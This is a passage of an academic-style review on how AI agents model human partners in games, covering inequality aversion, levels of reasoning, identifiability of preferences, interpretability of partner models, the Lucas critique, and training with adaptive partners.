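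Returning cooperation shows the opposite pattern. The formula predicted far too many cooperators, but people with a higher β were more likely to cooperate, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.055). Returning cooperation is also the only decision in the table whose prediction does not depend on what people expect others to do, so wrong beliefs may explain some of the failures in the other rows.

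Although the model predicted individuals poorly, their choices were related across games. Those who returned cooperation also tended to cooperate first (correlation 0.43), put more into the pot (0.41) and make higher offers (0.49). About a third of the participants were consistently cooperative or consistently uncooperative across four decisions. People seem to have some tendencies that persist across games, but α and β do not capture them well. Blanco and colleagues suggest that different games bring out different motives, and that the formula can reproduce the effects of several of them at the group level. If so, a model fitted to one game would be reliable only in games where the same motives dominate, and those games are hard to identify in advance.

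The group-level result is useful to an agent that meets a stranger, because a population estimate of α is about all it can have. The individual result matters to an agent that has bargained with someone and now has to share a task with them. Its estimate of that person's α would be of little use in predicting whether they will contribute. The agent would predict this better by remembering whether the person returned a favour.

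### Does a person have a level?

The cognitive hierarchy model fits many games almost as well with one average number of thinking steps, τ, as with a separate value for each game. This result is also about groups, so it doesn't show whether each person keeps the same level of reasoning across games. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, using ten games with 116 students and no feedback between games.

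In the four undercutting games, two players each choose a number and try to go exactly one below the other. In the simplest version, the numbers run from 1 to 7, and 4 beats anything higher. A level-1 player, who expects the other to choose at random, picks 4. A level-2 player picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and anyone who reasons further picks 1, the equilibrium. In the six guessing games, each player has their own range of numbers and earns more the closer their guess is to a given multiple of the other player's guess.

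| Comparison | Same level in both | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Between undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Between guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games against all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A person's level was fairly stable across the undercutting games, where only the payoffs or the range of numbers changed. It was barely stable across the guessing games, and a person's level in one family of games did not predict their level in the other. People's relative positions did not carry over either. Between the two families, the order of two players reversed in 25.0% of pairs, stayed the same in 22.7%, and involved a tie in the rest. Tests of intelligence, memory and reading emotions mostly did not predict a person's level.

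Even the group-level pattern did not hold in the guessing games, where the share of people classified as level-0 ranged from 1% to 43%. A population value of τ therefore can't always be assumed to hold in a new situation.

Georganas and colleagues think that people have many rules of thumb and that the setting determines which one they use. An earlier experiment with similar guessing games gave people longer instructions and tested whether they could work out best responses. In that experiment, 49% of guesses exactly matched the prediction for some level of reasoning, compared with 14% in theirs. If instructions have that much influence, an agent's tutorial or screen layout could change how its partner reasons even when the payoffs stay the same.

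Theories can also look more portable than they are because researchers tend to test them on similar games. Liang describes an earlier project with Drew Fudenberg on the level-1 model, which predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. They trained an algorithm to recognise games where the model would do badly, generated new games of that kind and had people play them. The model predicted play in the new games poorly, although people's choices still followed a consistent pattern that another model explained better.

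In the same project, the researchers examined games where a learned model was right and level-1 was wrong, and noticed that people were avoiding risk. Adding risk aversion to level-1 made it as accurate as the learned model on the existing data, and it still did well on new games. So a theory that fails in a new situation can sometimes be repaired with one extra parameter, provided there are data from situations where it fails.

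This evidence suggests that an agent can reasonably apply a person's estimated level to a close variant of a game the person has already played. When the rules change, the agent should return to a broad population estimate and start learning about the person again. The mixture of level-k prompts that Manning and Horton carried over to new games also modelled a population, so its success is consistent with individual levels being unstable.

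### Does broader training solve the problem?

Learned models might fail only because their training data is narrow. If a network learns from enough kinds of task, a payoff that would have been new to a small model may lie between cases the network has already seen. The smaller gap after training on three groups of gambles is some evidence for this.

Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments, is a prominent attempt at such breadth. Even its critics report that it predicts new people well in some tasks. One is the two-step task, where an initial choice usually but not always leads to a particular second choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which uses the LAPITHS framework for judging claims about what AI performance shows, gives Centaur's average log loss on this task as 0.51. That corresponds to a typical probability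 of 0.60 for the choice a person made, where a coin toss would give 0.50. When Centaur played the task itself, it also reproduced the split between people who plan ahead and people who repeat whatever was rewarded last time. This matters for a human proxy, which has to generate whole games and not only predict the next move.

According to the same critique, Centaur covers only three of the five areas of ability considered. It leaves out visual and spatial tasks and tasks that involve sensing and movement, which an agent's partner model would need to cover in a kitchen or on a road. Adding more experiments that people complete by reading and choosing would not cover these areas.

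A more basic objection is that Centaur contains no account of how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that such a model could fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, including data that did not come from humans. If so, Centaur's good predictions in familiar tasks are weak evidence that it will predict well in new ones. The lack of explanation doesn't matter to a designer who only needs predictions, as long as the new situation resembles some of the training tasks. When the rules of interaction are new, that resemblance is hard to judge. A good test would withhold every game of one type from training, such as all games with a common pot, and compare Centaur's predictions for them with those of a theory fitted to the same remaining games.

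### Learned households in a theoretical economy

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid model on a period that included a pandemic, which made the test harder than most. They applied behaviour cloning to survey records from 2014 to 2018 to learn how American households spend and work. They then placed the cloned households in a simulated economy whose budgets, production and markets follow economic theory, and tested them on records from 2020 to 2024.

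At the group level, the predicted distribution of household spending overlapped with the real one by 94.9%. For hours worked, the overlap was 78.0%, partly because the model predicted too few people without work. Each prediction starts from the household's previous spending or hours, so predicting changes is a harder test. The model explained only about 22% of the variation between households in spending changes and 11% in changes in hours. The errors were about as large in the training years, so the new period was not the main problem.

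The simulated economy, started from its 2014 state, then produced forecasts through the test years. For 2020 to 2024, its forecasts of the level of output had a typical error of about 2.5%, compared with 3.7% for a purely theoretical benchmark. Its errors in annual growth were about the same as the benchmark's, and neither model predicted the contraction of 2020. When Mi and colleagues fed the fall in working hours into the simulation, it reproduced the drop in spending and output and the rebound a year later. Structure of this kind can help a model predict the consequences of a change given as input, even if it could not have predicted the change itself.

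The researchers also let language-model agents test tax policies in the simulation before choosing one. In the pandemic scenario, this raised simulated output in 2025 by 10.3% compared with agents that chose without testing. Real households might respond differently. In a 1976 criticism of economic forecasting, Robert Lucas argued that a new policy changes what people expect and therefore how they decide, so behaviour recorded under the old policy may be a poor guide. The cloned households learned their behaviour under the taxes of 2014 to 2018, and the theory in the simulation covers budgets and markets but not how households would change their plans under an unfamiliar tax.

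## Which kind of model people can read and check

A designer wants to read a partner model to find its errors before the agent interacts with anyone. The agent's partner may want to know why the agent made a particular choice, and an auditor may want to know whether it treats some people unfairly. A theory-based model seems well suited to all three uses because it has only a few parameters, each with a name.

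People can sometimes check a theory-based model just by reading its named weights. In the driving experiment by Swamy and colleagues, anyone reading the theory's weights could have seen whether the predicted driver would ever make room for another car. The neural network wrongly predicted a driver who would not, and because its weights had no names, reading them would not have revealed the fault. A designer could still have found it by testing, for example by checking whether the predicted speed changed when the robot moved over.

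An auditor can also use named parameters to spot an unfair policy. Suppose an agent that bargains for a shop estimates α, how much people dislike getting less than the other side, separately for each group of customers. It will offer a quarter of the gain to a group with α = 0.5 and a third to a group with α = 1, so the group that is more tolerant of inequality gets a smaller share. The auditor can see this from the two values of α. An agent trained with a clone of the same customers might make the same offers, but the auditor would have to compare many of them to notice.

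Explaining a choice to the partner is harder. If the agent says "I offered you a third because you dislike unequal splits", the explanation is true only if that dislike is why the partner refused earlier offers. A fitted α alone cannot show this, because a different theory may fit the same refusals.

### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose a responder in an ultimatum game refuses 20% of a pie worth 1. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, anyone with α above 1/3 refuses this offer. But a selfish person who chooses noisily may refuse it too. With a noise parameter λ of 1, the quantal response formula gives that person a refusal probability of 1/(1 + e^0.2), or about 0.45.

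An even split can separate the two explanations. A person who dislikes inequality and makes no mistakes always accepts it, so a single refusal would rule out that explanation. The noisy selfish person refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 0.38. If the responder then accepts five even splits, the probability of the whole record is 1 for the inequality-averse person and 0.45 × 0.62⁵, or about 0.04, for the noisy one. Someone who began with even odds should now favour inequality aversion by about 24 to 1.

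Real people probably dislike inequality and also make mistakes. The choice of offers then matters more than their number.

| α | λ | Refuses 20% | Refuses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45% | 38% |
| 1/6 | 2 | 45% | 27% |
| 1/4 | 4 | 45% | 12% |

A thousand more offers of 20% would not distinguish these three people. An even split involves no inequality, so how often a person refuses it depends only on λ. The designer can therefore estimate λ from even splits, and then α from the refusals at 20%. Statisticians call a model identified, or identifiable, when no two settings of its parameters predict the same behaviour in every situation.

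The agent should treat the two kinds of responder differently. To maximize its own payoff, it should offer 1/3 to the inequality-averse person (α = 1) and keep 2/3. The noisy selfish person hardly reacts to the size of the offer, so the agent does best by offering nothing, which that person accepts half the time. If the agent confuses the two, it earns 0 instead of 2/3 from the inequality-averse person, or 0.39 instead of 0.5 from the noisy one. An agent designed to help would propose a fairer split to someone who dislikes inequality, but might give someone who makes mistakes a clearer screen or a chance to reconsider.

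### Separating preferences from beliefs

Generous offers are similarly ambiguous. In the experiment by Gal and colleagues, people often offered more than the responder needed. They may have liked being generous, or they may have wrongly believed that a smaller offer would fail. If an agent said it would accept less, people with the false belief could change their offers, but people who enjoy giving probably wouldn't.

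Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, built a model to separate these explanations. They used a version of Colored Trails in which the responder may also have an outside offer that the proposer cannot see. One set of weights describes how much the proposer values each player's gain. Another describes what the proposer thinks the responder values, and a further number stands for the expected appeal of the outside offer. The expected utility of an offer O is

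EU(O) = U(O) · P(accept O)

where U is the proposer's own utility and P is the chance of acceptance that the proposer believes in. The proposer then chooses noisily among the possible offers.

The proof that the model is identified relies on the shape of this product. In the simplest case, an offer has a single feature that both players like. As that feature grows, the believed chance of acceptance approaches 1, and expected utility approaches a straight line whose slope is the proposer's own weight on the feature. The curve at smaller values then determines the beliefs. The proof covers one type of proposer and offers of any size, including far larger ones than the game allows, so it does not guarantee that a real data set will be informative enough.

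The researchers fitted the model to 536 offers from 69 people and compared it with more restricted versions. The table shows the typical probability that each version gave to the offer a person made, calculated from the researchers' measure of fit. These probabilities are low because proposers had roughly 40 to 400 offers to choose from.

| Assumption about proposers | Typical probability of the actual offer |
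|---|---|
| They choose at random | 0.67% |
| They think responders share their preferences | 1.11% |
| They do not reason about the responder | 1.20% |
| They have correct beliefs about responders | 1.68% |
| They all share the same beliefs, right or wrong | 1.69% |
| Different types have different beliefs, right or wrong | 1.71% |

Proposers clearly did not assume that responders shared their preferences. Ficici and Pfeffer also conclude that proposers had "slightly incorrect beliefs", but the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). In a representative fit, about a quarter of proposers thought that 97% of responders cared mainly about their own gain, when the true share was about 67%. An advantage of a readable model is that a designer can check a statement like that against what responders do.

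An identified model can still be wrong. The researchers mention a third explanation for generosity, that cautious people give more to avoid the risk of a refusal. Their model has no parameter for caution, so cautious behaviour would show up in its estimates of preferences or beliefs.

Readable weights did not prevent an error in their companion study, *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information* (2008), where two proposers compete for one responder. Some agents played a best response to a fitted model of the responder, which had just two named weights for each type of person. The model predicted that aggressive offers would succeed. With 59 new people and 45 starting positions, the best of these agents had about 15 offers accepted and earned 1,575 points, while an agent that imitated human proposers had about 26 accepted and earned 1,739. The researchers suggest that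 the responder model did not generalise well to the new people, which became clear only when the agents played.

### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from how well they pursue it. They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores outcomes, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any reward function, some planner produces that same behaviour, for example one that ignores the rewards.

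Take a responder who always refuses 20% and accepts 50%. Here are three explanations:

- They want fair splits and choose well.
- They want unfair splits and always choose what they want least.
- They want nothing in particular and follow a fixed habit.

All three can be made to predict the same behaviour in every game, so more observations would not distinguish them. This does not matter if an agent only needs predictions. But an agent that tried to satisfy the person's wishes would propose an even split if it believed they wanted fairness, and might impose a 20% share if it believed they wanted the opposite.

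Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. The habit explanation is little longer than a description of the behaviour, and reversing both the person's wishes and their competence adds almost nothing to the length of the sensible explanation. A realistic account of human biases is likely to be longer than the habit explanation. This part of the argument is less formal, because it relies on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as one.

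The result is compatible with Ficici and Pfeffer's proof, which assumes, as the ultimatum example does, that people choose an option more often when they value it more. The logit formula builds this in by requiring λ to be positive. Reversing the signs of λ and of every utility would give the same probabilities.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions". Few people would object to the assumption that others tend to choose what they value, but the assumption in Boltzmann-rational models that mistakes are random is much more doubtful. A theory-based model at least has these assumptions in its equations, where critics can find them. Behaviour cloning avoids the problem by not representing what people want, so an agent cannot learn from a clone what would help those people.

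### Theories that fit anything

A theory can be easy to read and still explain little if it would have fitted almost any behaviour. Yu and colleagues proved that any fixed way of playing can be explained by some private goal, so finding a goal that fits shows little by itself.

The Fehr–Schmidt formula without noise is stricter. If a responder faces offers of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, there are 32 possible patterns of acceptance and refusal. The formula allows only five of them, because it predicts that everyone accepts an even split and that anyone who accepts a smaller offer also accepts every larger one up to that split. A person who consistently accepted 20% but refused 40% would refute it. A table with a separate entry for each offer could fit all 32 patterns, so none of them would refute it.

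Counting patterns works less well for noisy models, which give every pattern some probability. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore measure how closely a model can fit made-up behaviour. They generate random data that obey a few mild rules, such as that people prefer more money to less, and fit the model to each data set. Restrictiveness is the average of

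(error of the fitted model) / (error of a naive model)

Restrictiveness ranges from 0 for a model that can fit anything the rules allow to 1 for a model that does no better than the naive model. The table compares it with completeness on real data.

| Model | Predicts | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Values of gambles | 3 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory with probability weighting only | Values of gambles | 2 | 91% | 0.49 |
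| Cognitive hierarchy | First play in games | 1 | 44% | 0.92 |
| Level-1 with noise | First play in games | 1 | 73% | 0.93 |
| Cognitive hierarchy with noise | First play in games | 2 | 73% | 0.82 |

Prospect theory also achieved 71% on made-up data, which makes its 95% less impressive. None of the three game models exceeded 28% on any made-up data set, so their success with real players reflects something specific to how people play. Noisy level-1 does as well as the noisy hierarchy and has one fewer parameter, so adding higher levels would give readers more to interpret with almost no gain in accuracy. Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that the hierarchy would do better with people who have learned from playing the same games repeatedly.

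Much of a theory's content may lie in its usual parameter values. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) took these values from the published literature instead of fitting them to the test data. Prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility theory kept 85%, but disappointment aversion, another theory of choice under risk, kept only 3%. The equations alone ruled out little behaviour, and the usual parameter values ruled out most of the rest. These results concern gambles, but they suggest that designers of partner models should state a plausible range for α before fitting it and treat a value far outside that range as a warning.

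### Readable findings from learned models

People can also derive a readable measure from a network. Zhu and colleagues did this with the hybrid model in which a network sets how noisily people choose in each game. They used LASSO, a form of regression that drops features with little predictive value, to find which features of the games predicted the network's noise settings. LASSO kept seven of the 18 candidate features, and these form a complexity index that anyone can calculate from a payoff table.

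| Feature of the game | Weight in the index |
|---|---|
| The player's highest possible payoff minus the other player's | 0.85 |
| Some equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 |
| Variance of the player's own payoffs | 0.40 |
| Steps of reasoning needed to reach a stable choice | 0.38 |
| The player's highest possible payoff | 0.30 |
| Difficulty of weighing one action's advantages against the other's | 0.28 |
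| Difference between the players' payoffs across outcomes | −0.09 |

A higher score means noisier choices. The stag hunt with payoffs of 8, 3 and 1 gets a large reduction because joining together is an equilibrium and gives both players their best result.

In a preregistered test with 500 new games and 1,008 people, players took longer on games with a higher index (correlation 0.23) and felt less certain of their choices (0.24). Their choices also depended less on which action had the higher expected payoff. The index therefore captures a real difference between games, though it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in certainty.

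The index is also an incomplete summary of the network, explaining only a third of the variation in the noise settings. Two of the seven weights, including the one on the player's highest payoff, have the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. That payoff also enters the feature with the largest weight, so interpreting either weight separately is risky. Still, the researchers found a pattern missing from existing theories, and others can now test it.

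Liang describes another case, in which researchers examined which inputs mattered most to an algorithm that predicted repeated play. They found that people mentally sorted their actions into two classes and avoided repeating themselves within a class. Adding this habit to an existing theory made the theory as accurate as the best algorithm. As in the study by Zhu and colleagues, researchers had to interpret what the algorithm had learned.

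### Partner models written as programs

In a newer approach, a language model describes a person's behaviour as computer code. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called ROTE, in which a language model is given a short record of someone's actions and writes many short Python programs that might have produced it, such as one that carries toys to chairs. ROTE then weights the programs by how well they match the record. If it allows a 10% chance of error and there are six possible actions, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02, so one wrong prediction reduces a program's weight 45-fold relative to a program that predicted correctly. ROTE predicts the next action by a vote among the remaining programs.

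Ten people acted out ten scripts in a grid world, such as patrolling clockwise. ROTE predicted their actions better than behaviour cloning did, and about as accurately as other people who watched the same records. Those observers were better at predicting some scripts, including the clockwise patrol. With scripted agents, ROTE's programs also transferred to new layouts better than the alternatives did.

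This test suited programs because the participants followed scripts and had no partner to react to. Even so, ROTE predicted their behavior best when the language model had some freedom in how it wrote the code. The study measured only prediction, not whether people could find errors by reading the programs. A weighted vote among many programs is also harder to read than a single program.

Other researchers make readability or theory part of the design. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), AlphaEvolve, a program-writing system, produces models of people in repeated games. Each model gets one score for how well it predicts a person's held-out choices and another for how understandable it is to a fellow scientist. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) has a language model write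 a new theory-based model for each situation, with explicit goals, beliefs and costs. Each model treats people as acting efficiently on beliefs that fit what they see, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Has readability helped anyone?

There is little evidence that readable partner models help designers or users. In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020), a robot tracks its teammate's mental state and offers an explanation when the person departs from the best plan. In a user study with a virtual cooking task, these explanations improved efficiency and the quality of the interaction. However, the benefit came from explanations the robot generated with its model, not from people reading and checking the model themselves.

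The best evidence on unfair assumptions comes from a learned model. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a display that shows users how a chatbot internally represents them and lets them change that representation. In a user study, the display made people more aware of biased behaviour and gave them ways to explore and reduce it. People can therefore inspect a learned model's assumptions too, provided that researchers can find them inside the network.

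But a display can also reassure people without helping them act. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed emotional-support chatbots and saw predictions of each chatbot's personality based on its internal workings. They needed this help because they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The display increased their trust but did not change their behaviour in the way the researchers expected. The display showed the chatbot's own traits, not its model of a partner, but a readable partner model could have the same effect.

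No study appears to have tested whether designers find more errors in a readable partner model than in an equally accurate network. Researchers could plant the same fault, such as a driver who never makes room for others, in an equation, a program and a network. They could then give each version to a different group of designers, with the usual testing tools, and count how many find the fault before the agent interacts with a person.

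## What happens when people adapt to the agent

A partner model that is accurate when an agent is deployed can become inaccurate later, because people notice what the agent does and change their own behaviour. For example, drivers who learn that a self-driving car always gives way may start to cut in front of it. Data the designers collected before anyone had encountered the car would not include this behaviour.

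### The Lucas critique

Economists had the same problem when they advised governments. Lucas criticized economists' forecasting models in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). These models consist of people's decision rules, such as how much firms produce at a given price. The best rule depends on what people expect, including what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the rules.

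One of his examples is the link between inflation and output. Suppliers who see the price of their own product rise cannot tell at once whether it has become more valuable or all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more in case it has become more valuable. Higher inflation therefore goes with higher output in historical data. But a government that tries to exploit this by raising inflation permanently gains nothing, because suppliers come to expect the higher inflation and stop responding to it.

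Lucas accepted that such models forecast well in the short run, but he objected to using them to compare policies, because a good forecasting record is no evidence that those comparisons are right. A cooperative agent compares policies whenever it searches for a best response, so it may still choose a poor policy when its partner model predicts held-out games well.

A clone is trained on how people responded to the partners they had at the time, usually other people, and it reproduces those responses even when the agent tries a new policy in simulation. A theory can do better if it separates what changes from what doesn't. Someone's dislike of unequal splits may survive a change in the agent's policy, but their expectations of the agent probably won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, even someone who strongly dislikes being ahead may cooperate only while they are fairly sure that their partner will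 too, and a few defections by the agent could end that confidence. To predict this, the theory also needs a correct account of how people learn, and its other parameters must stay the same when the agent's policy changes.

Lucas proposed treating a policy as a known rule and estimating how behaviour depends on that rule. Grossman writes in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that later economists showed this strategy is open to the same criticism. An AI agent might face a similar problem if its users expect frequent updates, since they may respond to the version they expect as well as to the current one.

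### Ten rounds of the stag hunt

Suppose an agent and a person play the stag hunt with payoffs of 8, 3 and 1 for ten rounds. The agent's model gives the person a fixed 0.2 chance of choosing the joint task. Joining would then earn an average of 2.4 a round (1 + 7 × 0.2), while playing safe earns 3, so the agent plays safe every round and ends with 30.

Now suppose that the person copies the agent's last move, and that the 0.2 is right only for the first round, when there is nothing to copy. An agent that always joins earns an average of 2.4 in the first round and 8 in each of the other nine, for a total of 74.4. An agent that relies on the fixed model earns less than half of that, even though the model is accurate about the first round.

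If the person had a fixed chance of 0.2, joining every time would earn only 24. The agent does not need to know in advance which is true, because it can start by joining and stop as soon as the person plays safe in any round after the first.

| Agent's policy | Average total if the person's chance is fixed at 0.2 | Average total if the person copies |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 30 | 30 |
| Always joint | 24 | 74.4 |
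| Joint until the person plays safe after round one | 28.7 | 74.4 |

The test loses the agent about 1.3 points if the person doesn't adapt and gains it 44.4 if they do, so it is worth running if the agent thinks there is at least a 3% chance that the person is a copier.

An agent that always plays safe will never discover its mistake. The copier joins in round one a fifth of the time and never again, so the recorded rate of joining over many such games would be 2%. Refitting the model to these records would make the agent more confident in playing safe, which caused the low rate.

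Other people may take longer to respond. Suppose a person best responds to the agent's average behaviour so far, a rule that game theorists call fictitious play. They will join once the agent has joined in more than 2/7 of all past rounds. After ten safe rounds, the agent must join five times in a row to reach that share, losing 2 points each time. After 100 safe rounds, it must join 41 times in a row. In the second case, an agent that gives up after 20 tries would wrongly conclude that the person never joins.

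### Why no agent can learn to work with everyone

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that the difficulty is general. In their setting, two players, Alice and Bob, play the same small game forever. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Her regret is the long-run average payoff she would have got by playing the best single action from the start, minus the average she actually gets.

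Some partners are impossible to learn to cooperate with. If Bob stops cooperating forever after one wrong move, and Alice does not know which move is wrong, she may ruin the game by finding out. Loftin and Oliehoek rule out such partners by assuming that, whatever has happened before, if Alice sticks to one action from now on, her average payoff settles at a value that depends only on that action. Bob meets this condition if he uses fictitious play in a fully cooperative game.

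Alice can still fail. In the game used for the proof, each player picks one of N options, and Alice scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose first that Alice experiments for a while and then settles on one option. Bob picks at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he reliably matches her only if she picks the option she was least likely to settle on. If she settled on any other option, they match one time in N, although the least likely one would have earned her 1 in every round.

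If Alice never stops experimenting, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current option and picks at random for that long. Only then does he start to match her. Every option would eventually earn her 1 a round, but she nearly always moves on too soon to see it. Tossing a coin between settling and exploring doesn't save her either. For any learning algorithm, some Bob causes a regret of at least roughly

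½ · ((N − 2)/N)²

which is 0.32 a round with ten options.

The Bob in this proof knows Alice's algorithm and uses it to frustrate her, which no ordinary user of an AI agent would do. His strategy may also be impossible to compute when Alice's algorithm settles in some runs and explores forever in others. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable Alice could succeed with every computable Bob. The theorem therefore gives little evidence about how often agents will fail with real people, but it does show that an agent can have no guarantee without some assumption about how its partner adapts.

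One sufficient assumption is that the partner's response to any steady behaviour becomes clear within a fixed number of rounds, whatever happened earlier. Algorithms with guarantees already exist for such partners, including people who react only to the last few moves. But the assumption excludes partners who use fictitious play, because the number of rounds needed to see their response grows with the length of the history.

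Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two other restrictions, though they do not prove that either is enough. Bob might adapt only when he expects to do better than he would with a simpler, fixed strategy. Or he might reason to a limited depth, so that a level-0 Bob never adapts, a level-1 Bob adapts to partners who don't, and a level-2 Bob takes into account that his partner is adapting to him.

### Practising with partners who adapt

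*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) bases a method for training agents on the idea of limited depth. It uses a version of *Overcooked* with three salads, each needing one ingredient from each player. The players cannot talk, so they must settle on the same salad by watching each other. They play together for several episodes in a row.

The training has three levels:

- Level-0 players follow fixed, hand-designed policies and take no account of their partner.
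- Level-1 players train with a set of level-0 players and learn to work out which salad the other is making.
- The level-2 agent trains with a set of level-1 players, so it learns how a partner who is watching it will respond.

Each level stays frozen while the next one trains, which prevents the two levels from inventing private signals together. In Hanabi, Cui and colleagues found that training one level at a time still produced such conventions, because each agent learned the quirks of a single partner. NestRL draws each training partner from a set. Its proof that private signals cannot arise assumes that one policy can do perfectly with every partner in the set, and much of the conclusion follows from that assumption. The experiment is more informative. Agents that trained together with simultaneous updates succeeded in 100% of episodes with their own partner and 19% with partners from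 other training runs. The nested agents' success rate dropped by between 5 and 28 percentage points.

The main comparison covered six designs, five existing ones and NestRL's own, each trained once with fixed partners and once with adaptive ones. The existing designs succeeded in about 95% of episodes with fixed partners. The table shows how often each design succeeded with new level-1 partners, who adapt.

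| Design | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |

A level-1 partner has learned to wait until the other player shows which salad they are making. An agent trained with fixed partners has also learned to wait, so both stand still. Agents built with existing designs committed to a salad first in only 23% to 46% of episodes.

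The choice of training partners mattered more than the agent's design. With the same training, three existing designs did better than NestRL's own, although PACE was ahead by only one percentage point. One of the three, Generalist, remembers earlier episodes but has no explicit partner model. The test favoured the nested agents because the same procedure produced both their training partners and the new partners, and people might adapt quite differently from those partners.

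A study with 25 people provides some reassurance. Each person played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, the best of the existing designs after ordinary training. Teams with NestRL delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for PACE (p = 0.024). Over the five episodes of a round, the success rate rose with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, a significant difference (p = 0.008). People also felt less rushed with NestRL. But the study didn't include a version of PACE with nested training or an agent trained with a behavioral clone of people, so it can't show how training with adaptive artificial partners compares with training with partners learned from human records.

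The level-1 partners are artificial. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may not adapt by reasoning about what their partner thinks. Someone might instead repeat whatever worked last time. The method also stops at level 2, and all its tests are fully cooperative.

### Theories of how people learn

Economists have studied how people change their play with experience since long before anyone trained agents to handle it. In one family of theories, people repeat actions that have worked well, which economists also call reinforcement learning. In another, people form beliefs about what others will do and respond to those beliefs. *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) combines the two.

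In their model, each action has an attraction, a running score that determines how likely the person is to choose it, for example through the logit formula. In a simple version, the score changes after each round according to

new attraction = φ · old attraction + w · payoff

where φ sets how slowly the person forgets. For the action the person took, w is 1 and the payoff is what they received. For an action they didn't take, the payoff is what they would have received, and w is a number δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0, people learn only from what happened to them. At δ = 1, they learn just as much from what might have been, and Camerer and Ho show that belief learning is a special case of the full model.

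In the stag hunt, δ determines whether an agent can win over a cautious partner by example. If the agent joins while the person plays safe, the person receives 3, which adds 3 to the attraction of playing safe. Joining would have paid 8, so its attraction grows by 8δ. If δ is above 0.375, each round like this makes joining more attractive relative to playing safe, even to a person who has never tried it. If δ is 0, the agent's example has no effect, and the agent has to wait until the person joins by chance.

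Camerer and Ho estimated δ at around 0.5 and φ at between 0.8 and 1 in three sets of experiments. On held-out data, the combined model generally predicted better than both reinforcement and belief learning, although belief learning did better in some games of pure conflict. An estimate of 0.5 would only slightly favour leading by example, and δ may differ between people and games. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong later replaced the main parameters with functions of the person's experience, leaving one parameter to fit. Over seven games, this version predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original did. They also measured the value of a learning theory by how much more players would have earned by following its advice, which is closer to what an agent needs than a measure of fit.

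### A learning theory against machine learning

The most direct comparison with learned models comes from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) used a simple learning model to predict how often people cooperate. Their data cover 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 people, who played a series of matches with randomly chosen partners. Each match had a fixed chance of continuing after every round.

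The model has six parameters, and experience changes only the chance that a person cooperates in the first round of a new match. The more they earned in the last match, the more this chance rises if they opened that match by cooperating, and the more it falls if they opened by defecting. After the first round, everyone follows the same fixed rule. They almost always cooperate if both players have just cooperated, almost never if both have just defected, and about a third of the time if the players made different choices.

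In a game where 43% of people cooperate at the start of their first match, the fitted model predicts that someone whose first match was five rounds of mutual cooperation has a 66% chance of opening the next one with cooperation. If they instead exploited a cooperator in the first round and both players then defected for four rounds, the predicted chance is 31%.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder compared this model's prediction errors with those of several machine-learning methods that predicted cooperation from features of the game and session.

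| What the models had to predict | Error of the learning theory | Error of the best machine-learning method |
|---|---|---|
| New sessions of familiar kinds | 0.0138 | 0.0143 |
| Kinds of game missing from the training data | 0.0177 | 0.0235 |
| Second halves of sessions, from first halves of others | 0.0220 | 0.0254 |

The difference in the first row is not significant, and the difference in the second just misses significance. The third is significant, and it is the most relevant to an agent whose users will have more experience than the people in its records. However, machine learning had few training examples, because each session counted as only one when the task was to predict its average. All of these people played with other people, so even the third test does not involve a partner with an unfamiliar policy.

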